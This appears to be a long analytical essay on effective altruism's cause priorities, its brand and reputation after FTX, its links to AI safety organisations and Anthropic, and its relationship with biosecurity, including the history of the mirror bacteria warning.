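| AI character | How AI systems should behave in countless ordinary and unusual situations, and when they should refuse instructions |
| Digital minds and AI rights | Whether AI systems have welfare, and what economic and political rights they should have |
| Persuasion and reasoning | How to limit AI-driven manipulation, and how to use AI to help people think and cooperate |
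| Concentration of power | How to stop a small group from using AI to seize control, and how to preserve democracy |
| Gradual disempowerment | How to keep people from slowly losing influence as AI takes over more of the economy and government |
| Space governance | Who may claim and use resources beyond Earth |
| S-risks | How to prevent suffering on an enormous scale |
| Macrostrategy | Which large developments will matter most, and what to do about them first |

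MacAskill suggested that these areas might take up 30% or more of EA's teaching material, though he did not want them to receive equal weight. He also suggested that perhaps 15% of people in EA would work mainly on causes outside the traditional ones at first, rising to 30% or more, and that at least half would consider moving into such causes within a few years.

He thought the areas were important, suited to people with EA's habits of mind, and badly neglected. AI safety had MATS and many other fellowships, but the pipeline for many of these problems was "almost nonexistent". Eli Rose replied that his team at Open Philanthropy was open to funding field-building in more of the areas than it received applications for, so money was not the only obstacle.

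The lack of organisations also limits how many people can usefully start now. MacAskill compared the situation to that of AI takeover and biological risk around 2014, when people were discussing the problems but could find few jobs in those areas. He expected most people to follow other careers until the new areas were ready, and then switch. This plan depends heavily on *s*, and it will fail if people take good jobs in AI safety, become specialists, and never leave.

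But moving from AI safety to a related problem is much easier than moving to malaria. If 30% of a field's members would move to a related problem, instead of the 10% assumed earlier, the first threshold in the model falls from 14% to 7%. MacAskill wanted AI safety student groups to cover more of the problems on his list, while existing alongside EA groups and holding joint events with them. So a funder could act on much of his argument by broadening the field.

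He also thought that the move away from EA-first recruitment, which Zabel had recommended, might have been right at the time but had gone too far. Zabel agreed and was glad he had challenged it. Since she had made one of the main arguments for the move, her agreement is some evidence that it went further than its supporters intended.

### Whether principles can protect old causes

MacAskill supports the principles-first approach but worries that people can claim to follow it while promoting the same few causes as before. A movement can be open to new causes without dividing its attention evenly, as long as a new cause can gain attention when the case for it is good. MacAskill compared EA to Y Combinator, which invests in whichever startups it expects to make the most money, and recently those have mostly been AI companies.

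David Reinstein, one of MacAskill's readers, did not see why promoting principles would protect existing causes, and asked for a prominent example. Another reader shared MacAskill's impression but gave no example either. CEA's figures for its 2023 conferences partly fit that impression. Robinson divided all the cause-specific talks on the main stages between existential risk, global health and animal welfare, and had no separate category for newer causes. But some talks may have covered newer problems under those headings, and the conferences took place two years before MacAskill wrote.

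A reader, zdgroff, agreed that problems beyond AI takeover deserved more attention, but thought that too much focus on AI would hide how general the principles are. A newcomer who sees EAs working on poverty, animals and pandemics can tell that the same ideas lead to different conclusions. The reader would be concerned if AI took up more than 50–60% of the discussion. The reader also noted that animal welfare could be split just as finely, into farmed animals, wild animals and invertebrates, so the length of MacAskill's list of AI causes partly reflects how he chose to divide them.

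Other critics questioned whether these were the right causes to add. Jakob Lohmar argued that, with ten or twenty candidates, EA should put more effort into finding out which were promising and less into promoting them all. Another reader suspected that EAs overrated topics involving philosophical speculation because the kind of person who joins EA finds it fun. A third pointed out that AI ethicists outside EA were already working on some of the problems, including AI's effects on democracy. If so, part of the missing pipeline may already exist where EA organisers haven't looked.

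Several people asked why MacAskill hadn't listed a pause in AI development, especially if some of the other problems might take decades to solve. He favoured slowing down, but thought short delays brought the largest gains. In his view, extending the most rapid period of AI progress from six months to a year would help more than extending it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier. Michael Dickens replied that even a short pause would require international agreement and ways to enforce it, which people would have to prepare well in advance. He thought this work should rank at least as high as MacAskill's top causes.

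People also disagreed about whether the new areas matter if AI is likely to take over. The philosopher Toby Ord responded with an example that assumes a 90% chance that AI takes control and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's value in some other way. The chance of a future close to the best possible is then 1%. Eliminating either risk would raise it to 10%. Halving both would leave a 55% chance of avoiding each, which raises the overall chance to about 30%. Halving both would also probably be easier than eliminating either.

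The result depends on the second problem being nearly as serious as the first. MacAskill gave a less favourable example, with a 90% chance of takeover and other problems that would together halve the future's value. Eliminating takeover risk would raise the expected value from 5% of the best possible to 50%, while halving both problems would raise it to only 41%. He still thought a mixture was sensible because nobody was likely to eliminate the risk of takeover. Another reader, Robert M, rejected the assumption behind both calculations. He expected superintelligent AI to make nearly all decisions in place of humans, so he thought most work on AI character or democracy would be useful only if it helped to make that AI friendly.

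### How open the movement is in practice

A general movement can redirect people only if someone is checking whether they should switch causes. MacAskill says very few people in EA now try to work out which new causes it should take up, because most are busy with problems they have already chosen. David Moss, who helps run the EA Survey, agreed that EA was doing relatively little work comparing causes. People still compared projects within a cause, but that research takes the cause for granted.

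Many members rely on other people's conclusions instead. In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey (2022) reported often meeting highly involved EAs who had deferred on their cause or career without investigating it themselves. Deferring can make sense, for example when a donor can't evaluate hundreds of charities and will usually do better by trusting a full-time team. But if a thousand people choose AI safety because they trust the same ten advisers, their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence from those ten. Deference may also discourage people from testing unusual ideas. One commenter on *Ingroup Deference* argued that someone who defies a consensus is more likely to be wrong but creates more value if right.

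EA may still be more open than the alternatives. Denkenberger, a long-standing member, thought environmentalists and academics deferred considerably more than EAs did. Another reader, with nine years in physics and materials science, had found that academics deferred less than EAs. This reader said scientific papers have to support their claims with evidence, whereas EAs sometimes deferred to bloggers with no expertise. Both were describing their own experience and may have had different academic fields in mind.

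CEA has little expertise of its own in comparing causes, so it has given some weight to the views of experienced people in EA organisations. Robinson worried that this could become an echo chamber. For example, CEA might survey people at the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting of people who help run EA, and find that they favour existential risk. It might then invite more specialists in existential risk to the next meeting, and their answers would seem to confirm the original result. These surveys are also small. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* had 25 respondents from the meeting.

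Critics had complained for years that such leaders did not represent the wider community. Todd argued in *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* that their priorities matched those of the community's most involved members. The 2024 survey shows a similar divide, with highly engaged respondents giving 39% of resources to longtermist causes and less engaged respondents 30%. But the comparison is still circular, because people who disagree about causes may become less involved or leave, and the remaining core will then agree more closely with the leaders.

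Robinson did not want to follow a vote of the whole community either, because people have put very different amounts of thought into the question. He thought CEA did not need to settle how much weight to give the experts, since its other reasons for choosing between causes also favoured existential risk. One reader replied that these reasons were less independent than they looked, because the causes CEA can get funding for affect who wants to work there, and the staff then decide which experts to trust. The reader pointed out that existential risk had not become more important when Bankman-Fried started giving money away, or less important when his fraud came to light.

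The reader suggested that nobody should judge organisers of general EA groups by which causes their members choose. Funders who wanted more people working on existential risk could pay for that openly. This would make the general groups more trustworthy, but funders would be supporting groups whose members might choose work the funders considered far less important.

In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, former CEA employee hbesceli (2026) describes such incentives in the grants they managed for EA groups from 2018 to 2021. CEA evaluated those groups mainly through stories of members who had gone on to potentially important jobs, so an organiser giving career advice had a financial reason to steer people towards jobs that CEA would recognise. hbesceli compares this to a university careers adviser who keeps their job only if students enter particular professions, and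 now considers CEA's evaluation method a mistake. The account is good evidence about how CEA set up the incentive, but hbesceli says it is difficult to tell what effect it had.

hbesceli also thinks that growth strengthens selection. It is easier to attract people who already accept EA's usual conclusions than people who share its principles but doubt those conclusions. The doubters get fewer opportunities, feel less welcome and drift away. If this is common, the people whom a general movement most needs in order to notice a mistake are among the first it loses.

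Other EAs thought the criticism went too far. Tristan Katz replied that EA has always aimed both to answer its question and to act on the answer. Katz compared this to a science teacher, who can explain climate change and encourage students to work on it while still teaching them to question evidence. When another reader asked whether EA's conclusions deserved as much confidence as climate science, Katz compared EA to economics or conservation biology instead, where experts know less. Jessica McCurdy, replying for CEA's growth team, said that a question helps nobody unless people act on the answer, and that CEA needed some way to measure whether they did. She accepted that every measure could distort behaviour.

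People may have to give up some openness to get anything done. Koehler wrote that it would be hard for EAs to stay open enough to change their minds while focusing enough on their chosen work to succeed, and called this challenge fairly central to EA. In her reply to hbesceli, she added that people who expect powerful AI soon have less time for debate and reasonably feel pressure to act before they are sure.

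### Deciding in advance when to broaden again

An organization can focus on one cause and remain open to others by writing down beforehand what would justify a change. After 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AGI, a reader proposed that it promise to return to a broader EA focus under specific conditions, such as AI investment falling below a stated number of billions of dollars a year or AI models failing to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The reader thought 80,000 Hours already had something similar in mind but wanted the conditions to be precise and public. Such conditions would reassure people working on other causes that a temporary emergency would not permanently redirect the whole movement.

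If an organisation publicly committed in advance to the conditions under which it would change its strategy, it would find it harder to keep moving its own deadline. 80,000 Hours kept its strategy when it moved its expected date for AGI to a later year. That may be reasonable, since AGI in 2033 would still be very important. But without such a condition, outsiders can't easily tell whether it made a sensible judgement or was reluctant to reverse a large decision.

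The proposed conditions would detect only one kind of mistake, in which AI turns out to be less urgent than expected. But AI could keep advancing quickly while safety research became crowded and the next person could do more good working on another problem, inside or outside AI. To cover that case, 80,000 Hours could compare a few neglected causes with AI safety every two years and publish the result. This would take staff time that could otherwise go to AI, and someone would have to choose who makes the comparison.

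## How a shared name affects reputation and trust

A new organisation that calls itself part of effective altruism starts with some of the movement's reputation. Donors who trust other EA organisations will read its proposal, and applicants will assume that its staff take evidence seriously. But it also becomes associated with everyone else who uses the name, including people it would never have hired.

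As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 organisations each have a 1% chance of a serious scandal in any year. An organisation with its own name faces only that 1% risk. If all 50 share a name, and a scandal at one hurts the rest, each has about a 40% chance of being damaged every year. If they instead use five names, with ten organisations under each, the chance falls to just under 10%. Real damage spreads less evenly than this, and an organisation that drops a shared name also loses the trust that came with it.

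*On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se* (Koehler, 2023) discusses similar worries among Koehler's colleagues. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, thought a label that covered global health, catastrophic risks and longtermism confused many people and sounded self-righteous. Niel, who worked with Koehler at 80,000 Hours, thought the shared label also made bad publicity in one area more likely to spread to others. Niel would rather one group simply said it wanted powerful AI to go well and another said the same about biosecurity, so neither had to defend a ranking of the world's problems.

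Koehler did not find this very persuasive. She agreed that comparing causes provokes people, but thought it was also one of EA's most attractive features. She doubted that separate fields would attract fewer people like Bankman-Fried. She guessed that huge stakes and ambitions draw such people in, and a movement to save the world from a pandemic would have both. If so, separate names would limit how far a scandal spreads without making one less likely.

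### What the public and students know

In 2023 the polling company YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with EA. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) argued that this figure was almost certainly wrong. People like to seem knowledgeable, and many assume they have heard of a phrase if they recognise the words in it. When Rethink Priorities invented the term "globally neutral advocacy", over 12% of respondents claimed to have heard of it. Its researchers therefore ask people to explain what EA means, and count only those whose explanations suggest that they know.

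Rethink Priorities surveyed 6,130 American adults for *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* in April 2022, seven months before FTX went bankrupt, so it had a baseline for comparison.

| Date of survey | American adults surveyed | Claimed to have heard of EA | Probably had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | About 1,300 | 16% | 3%, or about 1% on a stricter test |
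| February–April 2025 | About 5,600 | 12% | 1–2%, or about 1% on a stricter test |

The table shows that nearly all Americans had no opinion of EA for FTX to damage. It doesn't show that awareness fell, because the tests changed over the years. "Longtermism" was even less familiar than EA. In 2025 only 5% claimed to know it, fewer than the 8% who claimed to know the invented term. A movement that called itself longtermist would start with almost no public reputation.

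Rethink Priorities found in 2025 that 65–70% of people who had heard of EA felt positive about it and 20–28% felt negative. Those who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. These figures come from perhaps 60 to 110 people, so they are imprecise. The gap also doesn't prove that FTX changed anyone's mind, since people who follow financial scandals may be more suspicious of philanthropy in general.

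Rethink Priorities then described EA to everyone who hadn't heard of it. In this group, 57% reacted positively, 36% were neutral and 7% reacted negatively. Democrats liked the description more than Republicans did (67% to 50%), and approval had fallen slightly since 2024, especially among Republicans. But the description was about finding effective charities and mentioned neither billionaires nor FTX, so the survey measured how much people liked the ideas. That can be quite different from how they would react to a news story about the movement.

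Students seemed similarly unconcerned. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), a collection of survey results, includes campus interviews conducted between November 2022 and February 2023. Of the 233 students who had come across EA, only 13 mentioned FTX or its founder. However, the interviewers asked what EA meant and where students had heard of it. As one reader pointed out, a student could answer both questions without mentioning that the scandal had lowered their opinion. A direct question about concerns would have been more informative.

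In May 2023, CEA also asked university group organisers how worried they were about their group's image on campus. The average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two organisers mentioned FTX, and both said they had not seen any effect. The survey would have missed any organisers who had already quit over the scandal.

### The reaction inside the community

EA's own members reacted much more strongly. Rethink Priorities and CEA surveyed them in December 2022, a month after FTX's bankruptcy. Their satisfaction with the community had fallen by 0.5–1 points, to about 7.5 out of 10. More than 30% of respondents had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders or public figures, and 38% were less likely to associate with EA.

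People disagreed about how bad this was. The collection of results describes community sentiment as still positive, which is true on average. But people who would give EA three out of ten have mostly left and don't answer such surveys, so scores usually fall between about seven and nine and a half. On a range that narrow, one point is a large drop. Of the 951 people who rated their satisfaction both before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower score afterwards and 4% a higher one.

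Members' behaviour changed too. According to CEA's public data, the EA newsletter gained about 290 subscribers a month before the collapse and lost about 150 a month from December 2022 through August 2023. New pledges to give away a share of income through Giving What We Can fell by around 70%. Some of the decline may have happened because organisations had less money for outreach, or because a publicity campaign for a book by MacAskill had just ended.

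How leaders responded also affected trust. One member said the long silence afterwards had done the damage. Several leaders had stopped communicating, citing legal reasons, and six months later the member could not think of any major change the leaders had made. Other members were glad that people had become less deferential. If reported trust falls because members stop admiring their leaders uncritically, the community may be healthier as a result.

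### Officials, donors and job applicants

The FTX scandal could barely affect average public opinion of EA and still do great harm among the few people whose opinions matter most to a project. Suppose that a fifth of the people who have heard of EA also know about FTX, and that the scandal fully explains the 1.2-point gap in the 2025 survey. EA's average rating would then fall by 0.24 points among everyone who has heard of EA, but by 1.2 points among a group of officials who had all read about FTX.

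A national survey would also miss those officials. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so a survey of 5,600 reaches about one in 47,000. If 20,000 officials, congressional staff and journalists deal with AI policy, the survey will include fewer than one of them on average, so all 20,000 could refuse to meet anyone from EA without visibly changing the results.

In *How CEA's communications team is thinking about EA* (2023), the head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism saw no sign of a fall in general public sentiment but thought there might have been one among journalists and politicians. The collection of survey results also reports claims that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. One of its contributors, Ben, guessed that EAs in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles. When a reader asked if anyone planned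 to survey machine learning researchers and others in nearby professional circles, Ben said he knew of no such plan.

The only evidence about donors comes from people who were raising money at the time for CEA and related organisations. They reported that a couple of large donors became more cautious about funding EA movement-building because of FTX, and a few others gave more to make up for the lost FTX money. Ben's best guess was that, apart from the loss of that money, fundraising for specific causes had hardly suffered, while fundraising for EA community building had suffered mildly to moderately. If he was right, a separate name protected cause-specific fields to some extent, at least with donors who already knew them well.

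Job applicants also have reason to worry about a label, because an employer who reads "effective altruism" on a CV may think of Bankman-Fried, and the applicant will never find out. Zach and Oscar report that the damage to EA's image, "real and imagined", made some people nervous about taking communications jobs at CEA. One candidate had avoided applying for anything that would put EA on their CV, but changed their mind after reading an April Fools' post in which a CEA staff member made fun of people who call themselves "adjacent" to EA. CEA heard about this only because the candidate eventually applied.

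### The label in Washington

Journalists and officials also had a political reason to look into EA. On 13 October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped create in 2022. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, and a fourth senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

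Other outlets took up the subject. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) described Open Philanthropy in Fortune as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". That same week, Matsakis (2023) reported in Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded AI think tanks had recently appeared and that most had links to EA.

Some of the criticism was about policy and could have arisen under any name. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that concern about extinction would distract lawmakers from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. She also feared that a licensing system for advanced AI would favour a few large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy replied that such rules would mostly burden those companies.

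The accusation of concealment depended much more on names. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, EA or AI companies. Horizon replied that it did not promote particular policies, select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks, or assign them to particular offices. It also pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for similar fellows.

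An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document made the defence harder, because it said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so it did not contradict Horizon's account outright. The sentence about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's website, perhaps because the programme had changed as it became independent, but a suspicious reader could easily see its removal as a cover-up.

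Horizon's name doesn't mention EA, but this gave it little protection. During Donald Trump's second term, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* again covered Horizon's connection to EA and its first grant from Open Philanthropy. Reporters can find grants and former jobs in public records and online biographies. A new name can't remove these links, though an organisation can weaken them over time by finding other funders and hiring people with different backgrounds.

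### Anthropic's distance from EA

Anthropic's leaders tried to distance the company from effective altruism (EA) in 2025. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired that she was no expert on EA, didn't identify with the term, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was not a theme there.

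Several people in EA found this hard to believe. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, and her wedding website had described the couple as excited about effective altruism. Politico had already reported in 2023 that her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, was once Karnofsky's roommate. Zach Robinson, who runs CEA, sat on the trust that can choose some of Anthropic's directors. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* (2026), summarising a Financial Times article, reports that more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees had pledged to give 10% of their income, and that all seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their fortunes.

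Critics complained mainly about honesty and fairness. A member of the EA Forum wrote that Anthropic's evasiveness about facts anyone could check made it harder to trust the company when more was at stake. The complaint about fairness was that if a company hires people and raises money through a movement but won't admit that the movement helped, it leaves others to maintain the reputation it benefited from. If every successful organisation did the same, people would associate the movement's name mostly with organisations in trouble.

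Amodei and Askell also had defenders. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an EA thought the quotations were misleading on their own, and said that almost anyone would look bad if a journalist searched years of their statements for the worst lines. Others felt it was unfair to quote from a wedding website. A company can employ many effective altruists without being an EA organisation, and some of Anthropic's fiercest critics are EAs.

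Amodei could have said that many people at Anthropic care about EA's principles but that the company doesn't use the label. Critics would still have written about the connection, but they would have had less reason to call her dishonest.

Funding makes it even harder to separate the names. Many EA projects may soon depend on donations from people who own Anthropic shares. If one of those projects proposes a regulation that would hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic, a sceptical official may wonder about the project's motives. Calling it an AI safety organisation instead of an EA one wouldn't remove that doubt. The project might reduce the doubt by naming its funders publicly and supporting some rules that Anthropic opposes.

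The expected donations had revived attacks on EA by the summer of 2026. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) warned that billions of dollars were flowing to a movement that asks Americans "to care less about america". It began with a statement by more than 1,200 OpenAI and Anthropic employees urging the White House to slow their companies down, then turned to what those employees might do with their wealth. It named Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy as EA-aligned organisations about to become very powerful. Neither has "effective altruism" in its name, and Coefficient Giving had adopted its current name only nine months earlier.

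### What AI safety's own name can attract

In 2023 CEA's head of communications guessed that the EA brand was "neutral-to-harmful" for AI safety, and wanted to help build a coalition that did not use it. They planned to spend much of their time on AI communications without EA branding. A separate name is easiest to defend if the coalition includes people from outside EA. A computer scientist who worries about AI but dislikes utilitarianism, for example, has a good reason not to sign a letter from an EA organisation. If the coalition has the same members as before, journalists can report that it is still made up of people from EA.

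AI safety is also a shared name, used by researchers and by protesters whom most of those researchers have never met. In late 2025 OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown over an alleged threat from an activist, reportedly a senior member of a protest group called Stop AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how Stop AI and another group, PauseAI, quickly condemned violence. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, but it cannot control people outside the group.

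Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, had argued two months before that a popular movement would expose serious AI safety organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". He also expected simplistic ideas to take over such a movement. A think tank that had carefully avoided the EA name might then have to explain to a senator that it had no connection to protesters blocking an office door.

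Protesters can also help the moderates around them. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021. The public disliked the tactic, but Social Change Lab credits the protests with drawing much more attention to home insulation. More moderate groups then made progress on policy. Rogers warned that violence can instead discredit everyone.

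It isn't obvious which effect would be larger for AI. Almost everyone already agreed that warm houses were good, whereas people still disagree about whether advanced AI could kill them. AI protests have also mostly been small and peaceful, including a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a network of political action committees funded by the technology industry, launched with more than $100 million and opposes candidates who don't support its pro-AI agenda. A field that avoids protesters to protect its reputation may lose public support it needs against such opponents.

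### What to tell recruits

Honesty towards newcomers affects reputation, since a student who feels deceived may tell others, but it would matter even if nobody found out. Zabel's unease about EA-first recruitment concerns one side of the problem. An organiser might spend eight weeks on charity, animals and moral philosophy while privately counting the programme a success only if somebody takes a job in AI safety. If the funder judges the group the same way, as hbesceli says CEA once tended to, the course's central question is less open than it looks.

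An AI safety group can mislead people by leaving out its organisers' motives. The organisers might care mostly about the trillions of people who could live in the future, but teach only how to test a language model for dangerous behaviour. This hardly matters for a weekend workshop, just as a chemistry teacher doesn't have to explain why she thinks chemistry is important. It matters much more when the organisers advise a student to leave a medical degree, because their advice may depend on moral views that the student has never heard and might reject.

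Koehler considers EA more transparent than separate fields because it openly discusses which problems should come first. This is an advantage when organisers also explain their own conclusions. An EA group that hides its preference for AI may be less transparent than an AI safety group, whose name at least shows students what it wants them to work on.

A useful test is whether a student would have decided differently if she had known what the organisers knew. She might want to know who pays for the programme, what its organisers think the most important problem is and why, and what they hope participants will do afterwards. This fits in a paragraph on the sign-up page. Some students would read it and leave, which is a drawback if the group mainly wants many participants, but a hostile journalist would have much less to reveal. Horizon would have been in a stronger position in 2023 if its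 website had clearly explained the old sentence about catastrophic risks and why it was removed.

An AI safety group can be open without first teaching students population ethics, as long as the organisers answer honestly when someone asks why they care about AI safety.

### Whether to manage EA's brand

After FTX, CEA made improving EA's brand one of its main goals. Zach and Oscar say this is because a better reputation helps EA reach recruits and donors, makes it easier for EAs to work in other institutions, and improves morale within the community. Many people also benefit from EA's name without helping to maintain it, which Zach and Oscar hope to change. If more respected people say publicly that they belong to EA, others will find it easier to do the same.

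Zach and Oscar write that, by the end of 2025, this work had "not yet translated into impactful outcomes" outside the community. CEA began the year with one full-time communications employee and wanted seven. Five people joined and three left, so it ended with three. The number of social media followers rose by 15%, and the number of visitors who viewed at least three pages of the main EA website rose by 30%. Zach and Oscar note that the brand seemed to have stabilised, but they don't give CEA the main credit. Rethink Priorities ran its survey between February and April, too early for most of CEA's work that year to have affected the results.

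MacAskill thinks it has been harmful to have a "PR mentality", which means asking what is good for EA's brand instead of which ideas are true, important and underrated. In his view, years of talk about the brand mainly made online discussion wither and convinced more people that EA was finished. He also fears that people who get used to avoiding controversy will stop noticing uncomfortable truths. Since some problems matter far more than others, he argues, a slightly wrong focus could mean doing a tenth as much good.

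MacAskill adds that EA can no longer hope for everyone's approval. The left attacks its connections to billionaires, the right disliked its support for SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, and many people in technology blame it for the OpenAI board's brief removal of Sam Altman in 2023. He finds this liberating because, if EA will be controversial anyway, one more controversy does little harm, and its members can argue for what they believe, as Peter Singer has done for decades.

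This seems right about people who follow AI politics closely, but wrong about almost everyone else. At most about 2% of American adults know what EA is, and most people respond positively or neutrally when they hear it described, so EA still has a good deal of goodwill to lose. MacAskill also has little evidence that caution about publicity caused the online decline. FTX, the move of many leading thinkers into AI work, and competition from LessWrong could each explain part of it.

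CEA and MacAskill disagree less about what to do in practice. He does not object to reaching more people, and some of CEA's best-received work in 2025 was about speaking openly. Robinson publicly defended EA at its London conference, and the April Fools' post made people laugh at their own reluctance to use the name. Conflict is more likely when an unpopular idea threatens the brand, for example if an EA researcher concludes that AI systems deserve legal rights. A communications team might sensibly want to delay publication until a calmer moment, but MacAskill would want the researcher to publish.

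CEA also has to prepare for publicity it can't control. In early 2026, it expected Netflix to release *The Altruists*, a drama series about FTX, later that year. It didn't know how the series would portray EA, but many viewers would be hearing the name for the first time.

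## What biosecurity, animal welfare and global health gain and lose

Biosecurity aims to prevent or contain dangerous outbreaks, whether they start naturally, in a laboratory accident or in an attack. Health agencies and armies were working on it long before EA donors took an interest, and diplomats maintain a treaty that has banned biological weapons since 1975. According to the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, about 1,300 delegates from 88 countries attended the Global Health Security Conference in Kuala Lumpur in June 2026. The EA Global conferences of 2025 together drew little more than twice as many people across all causes.

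Most people who work on malaria or animal welfare can find colleagues and a job without EA. They can reasonably ask what they get from sharing a movement with AI safety, and whether they could get it elsewhere.

### Building on an existing profession

EA donors can strengthen biosecurity through people and institutions already in the field. The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship at Johns Hopkins, for example, takes people who have started careers in government, the armed forces, science or industry, and introduces them to one another and to senior experts. Its staff, unlike organisers of student AI safety groups, rarely have to persuade anyone that the problem is real.

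Donors also support established centres. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter about global catastrophic biological risks, reports that the philanthropic fund Sentinel Bio has supported work on AI and biosecurity policy at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Analysts funded this way can use their centre's existing contacts in government, which a new organisation might need years to build.

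New organisations are more useful for work that the older ones have little reason to do. Health agencies mostly work on current outbreaks, and rarely on the risk of a pandemic far worse than any on record. SecureBio works on detecting unfamiliar pathogens and tests how much AI models could help someone make them. Blueprint Biosecurity, which Jake Swett founded in 2023, works on protective equipment and on cleaning indoor air, for instance with far-ultraviolet light, which could work against a previously unknown germ. Longterm Wiki reports that Blueprint has grown from four employees to about 16, received roughly $1.85 million from Coefficient Giving, and published a 266-page plan for far-ultraviolet light.

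Staff and reports are evidence of growth, but they don't show that anyone is safer. A change in the law would be better evidence, and biosecurity groups are trying to get one. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. In 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped organise an open letter asking Congress to make these checks compulsory. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, alongside two people from Sentinel. Friendly relations between biosecurity and AI safety may well have helped get those signatures.

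Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. That is less than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 alone. Other donors can also match that total. Intercept, a new fund that aims to end respiratory infections, has $500 million.

Many of the newest ways into biosecurity are through AI safety programmes. The July newsletter lists biosecurity fellowships at MATS and two other AI safety organisations, and a biosecurity course at BlueDot Impact. MATS's *Geoff Ralston, Charlie Petty* lists Petty, who sits on Blueprint's board, as a mentor. Using these programmes takes few extra resources, since they already have staff and thousands of applicants. But people who enter the field this way will tend to study how AI changes biological risk, and biosecurity also needs people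 who understand masks and ventilation.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves, but living things use only one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria would have right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

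The immune system detects germs with sensors that fit natural molecules, so it might not notice an infection by mirror bacteria. The New York Times (2024) explained that most antibiotics would probably fail for a similar reason, and that in rivers or soil, viruses could not infect mirror bacteria and amoebae could not digest them. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (RAND, 2026) suggests that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years.

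Specialists had an earlier chance to notice the danger. After a team made the first mirror protein in 1992, chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out that mirror organisms would resist attack by normal life, but biologists did not take up the point because such organisms seemed far off. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects for America's National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became one of the group's favourite ideas. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was there, recalled that the group included no immunologists or experts on infectious disease.

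By then Open Philanthropy had spent about three years collecting research on the worst biological risks. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that someone on Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 the funder began supporting biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, which came to include mirror life. The New York Times gives Esvelt a larger role in starting this, saying that he became worried and then went to Open Philanthropy. The two accounts can both be true, and in either case a funder looking for neglected catastrophes supported the work well before most specialists were interested.

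The next stage depended on specialists. In February 2022 Esvelt explained his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he asked. Open Philanthropy's staff brought together scientists from several fields, who spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to prove the hypothesis wrong. Timothy Hand, an immunologist who heard about mirror life in 2024, was not worried at first, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering that immune cells have to recognise an invader before the body can start making those antibodies.

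Specialists also made the warning credible. The authors included Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate, and slides on the website of America's National Academies identify many of the others as members of a national academy. Kate Adamala, who had shared the original grant to explore mirror life, gave up work on mirror cells along with her colleagues. EAs without laboratories could not have made that sacrifice. EA donors also didn't pay for everyone's time. J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that the institute and its staff, including several of the authors, received no funding for the research.

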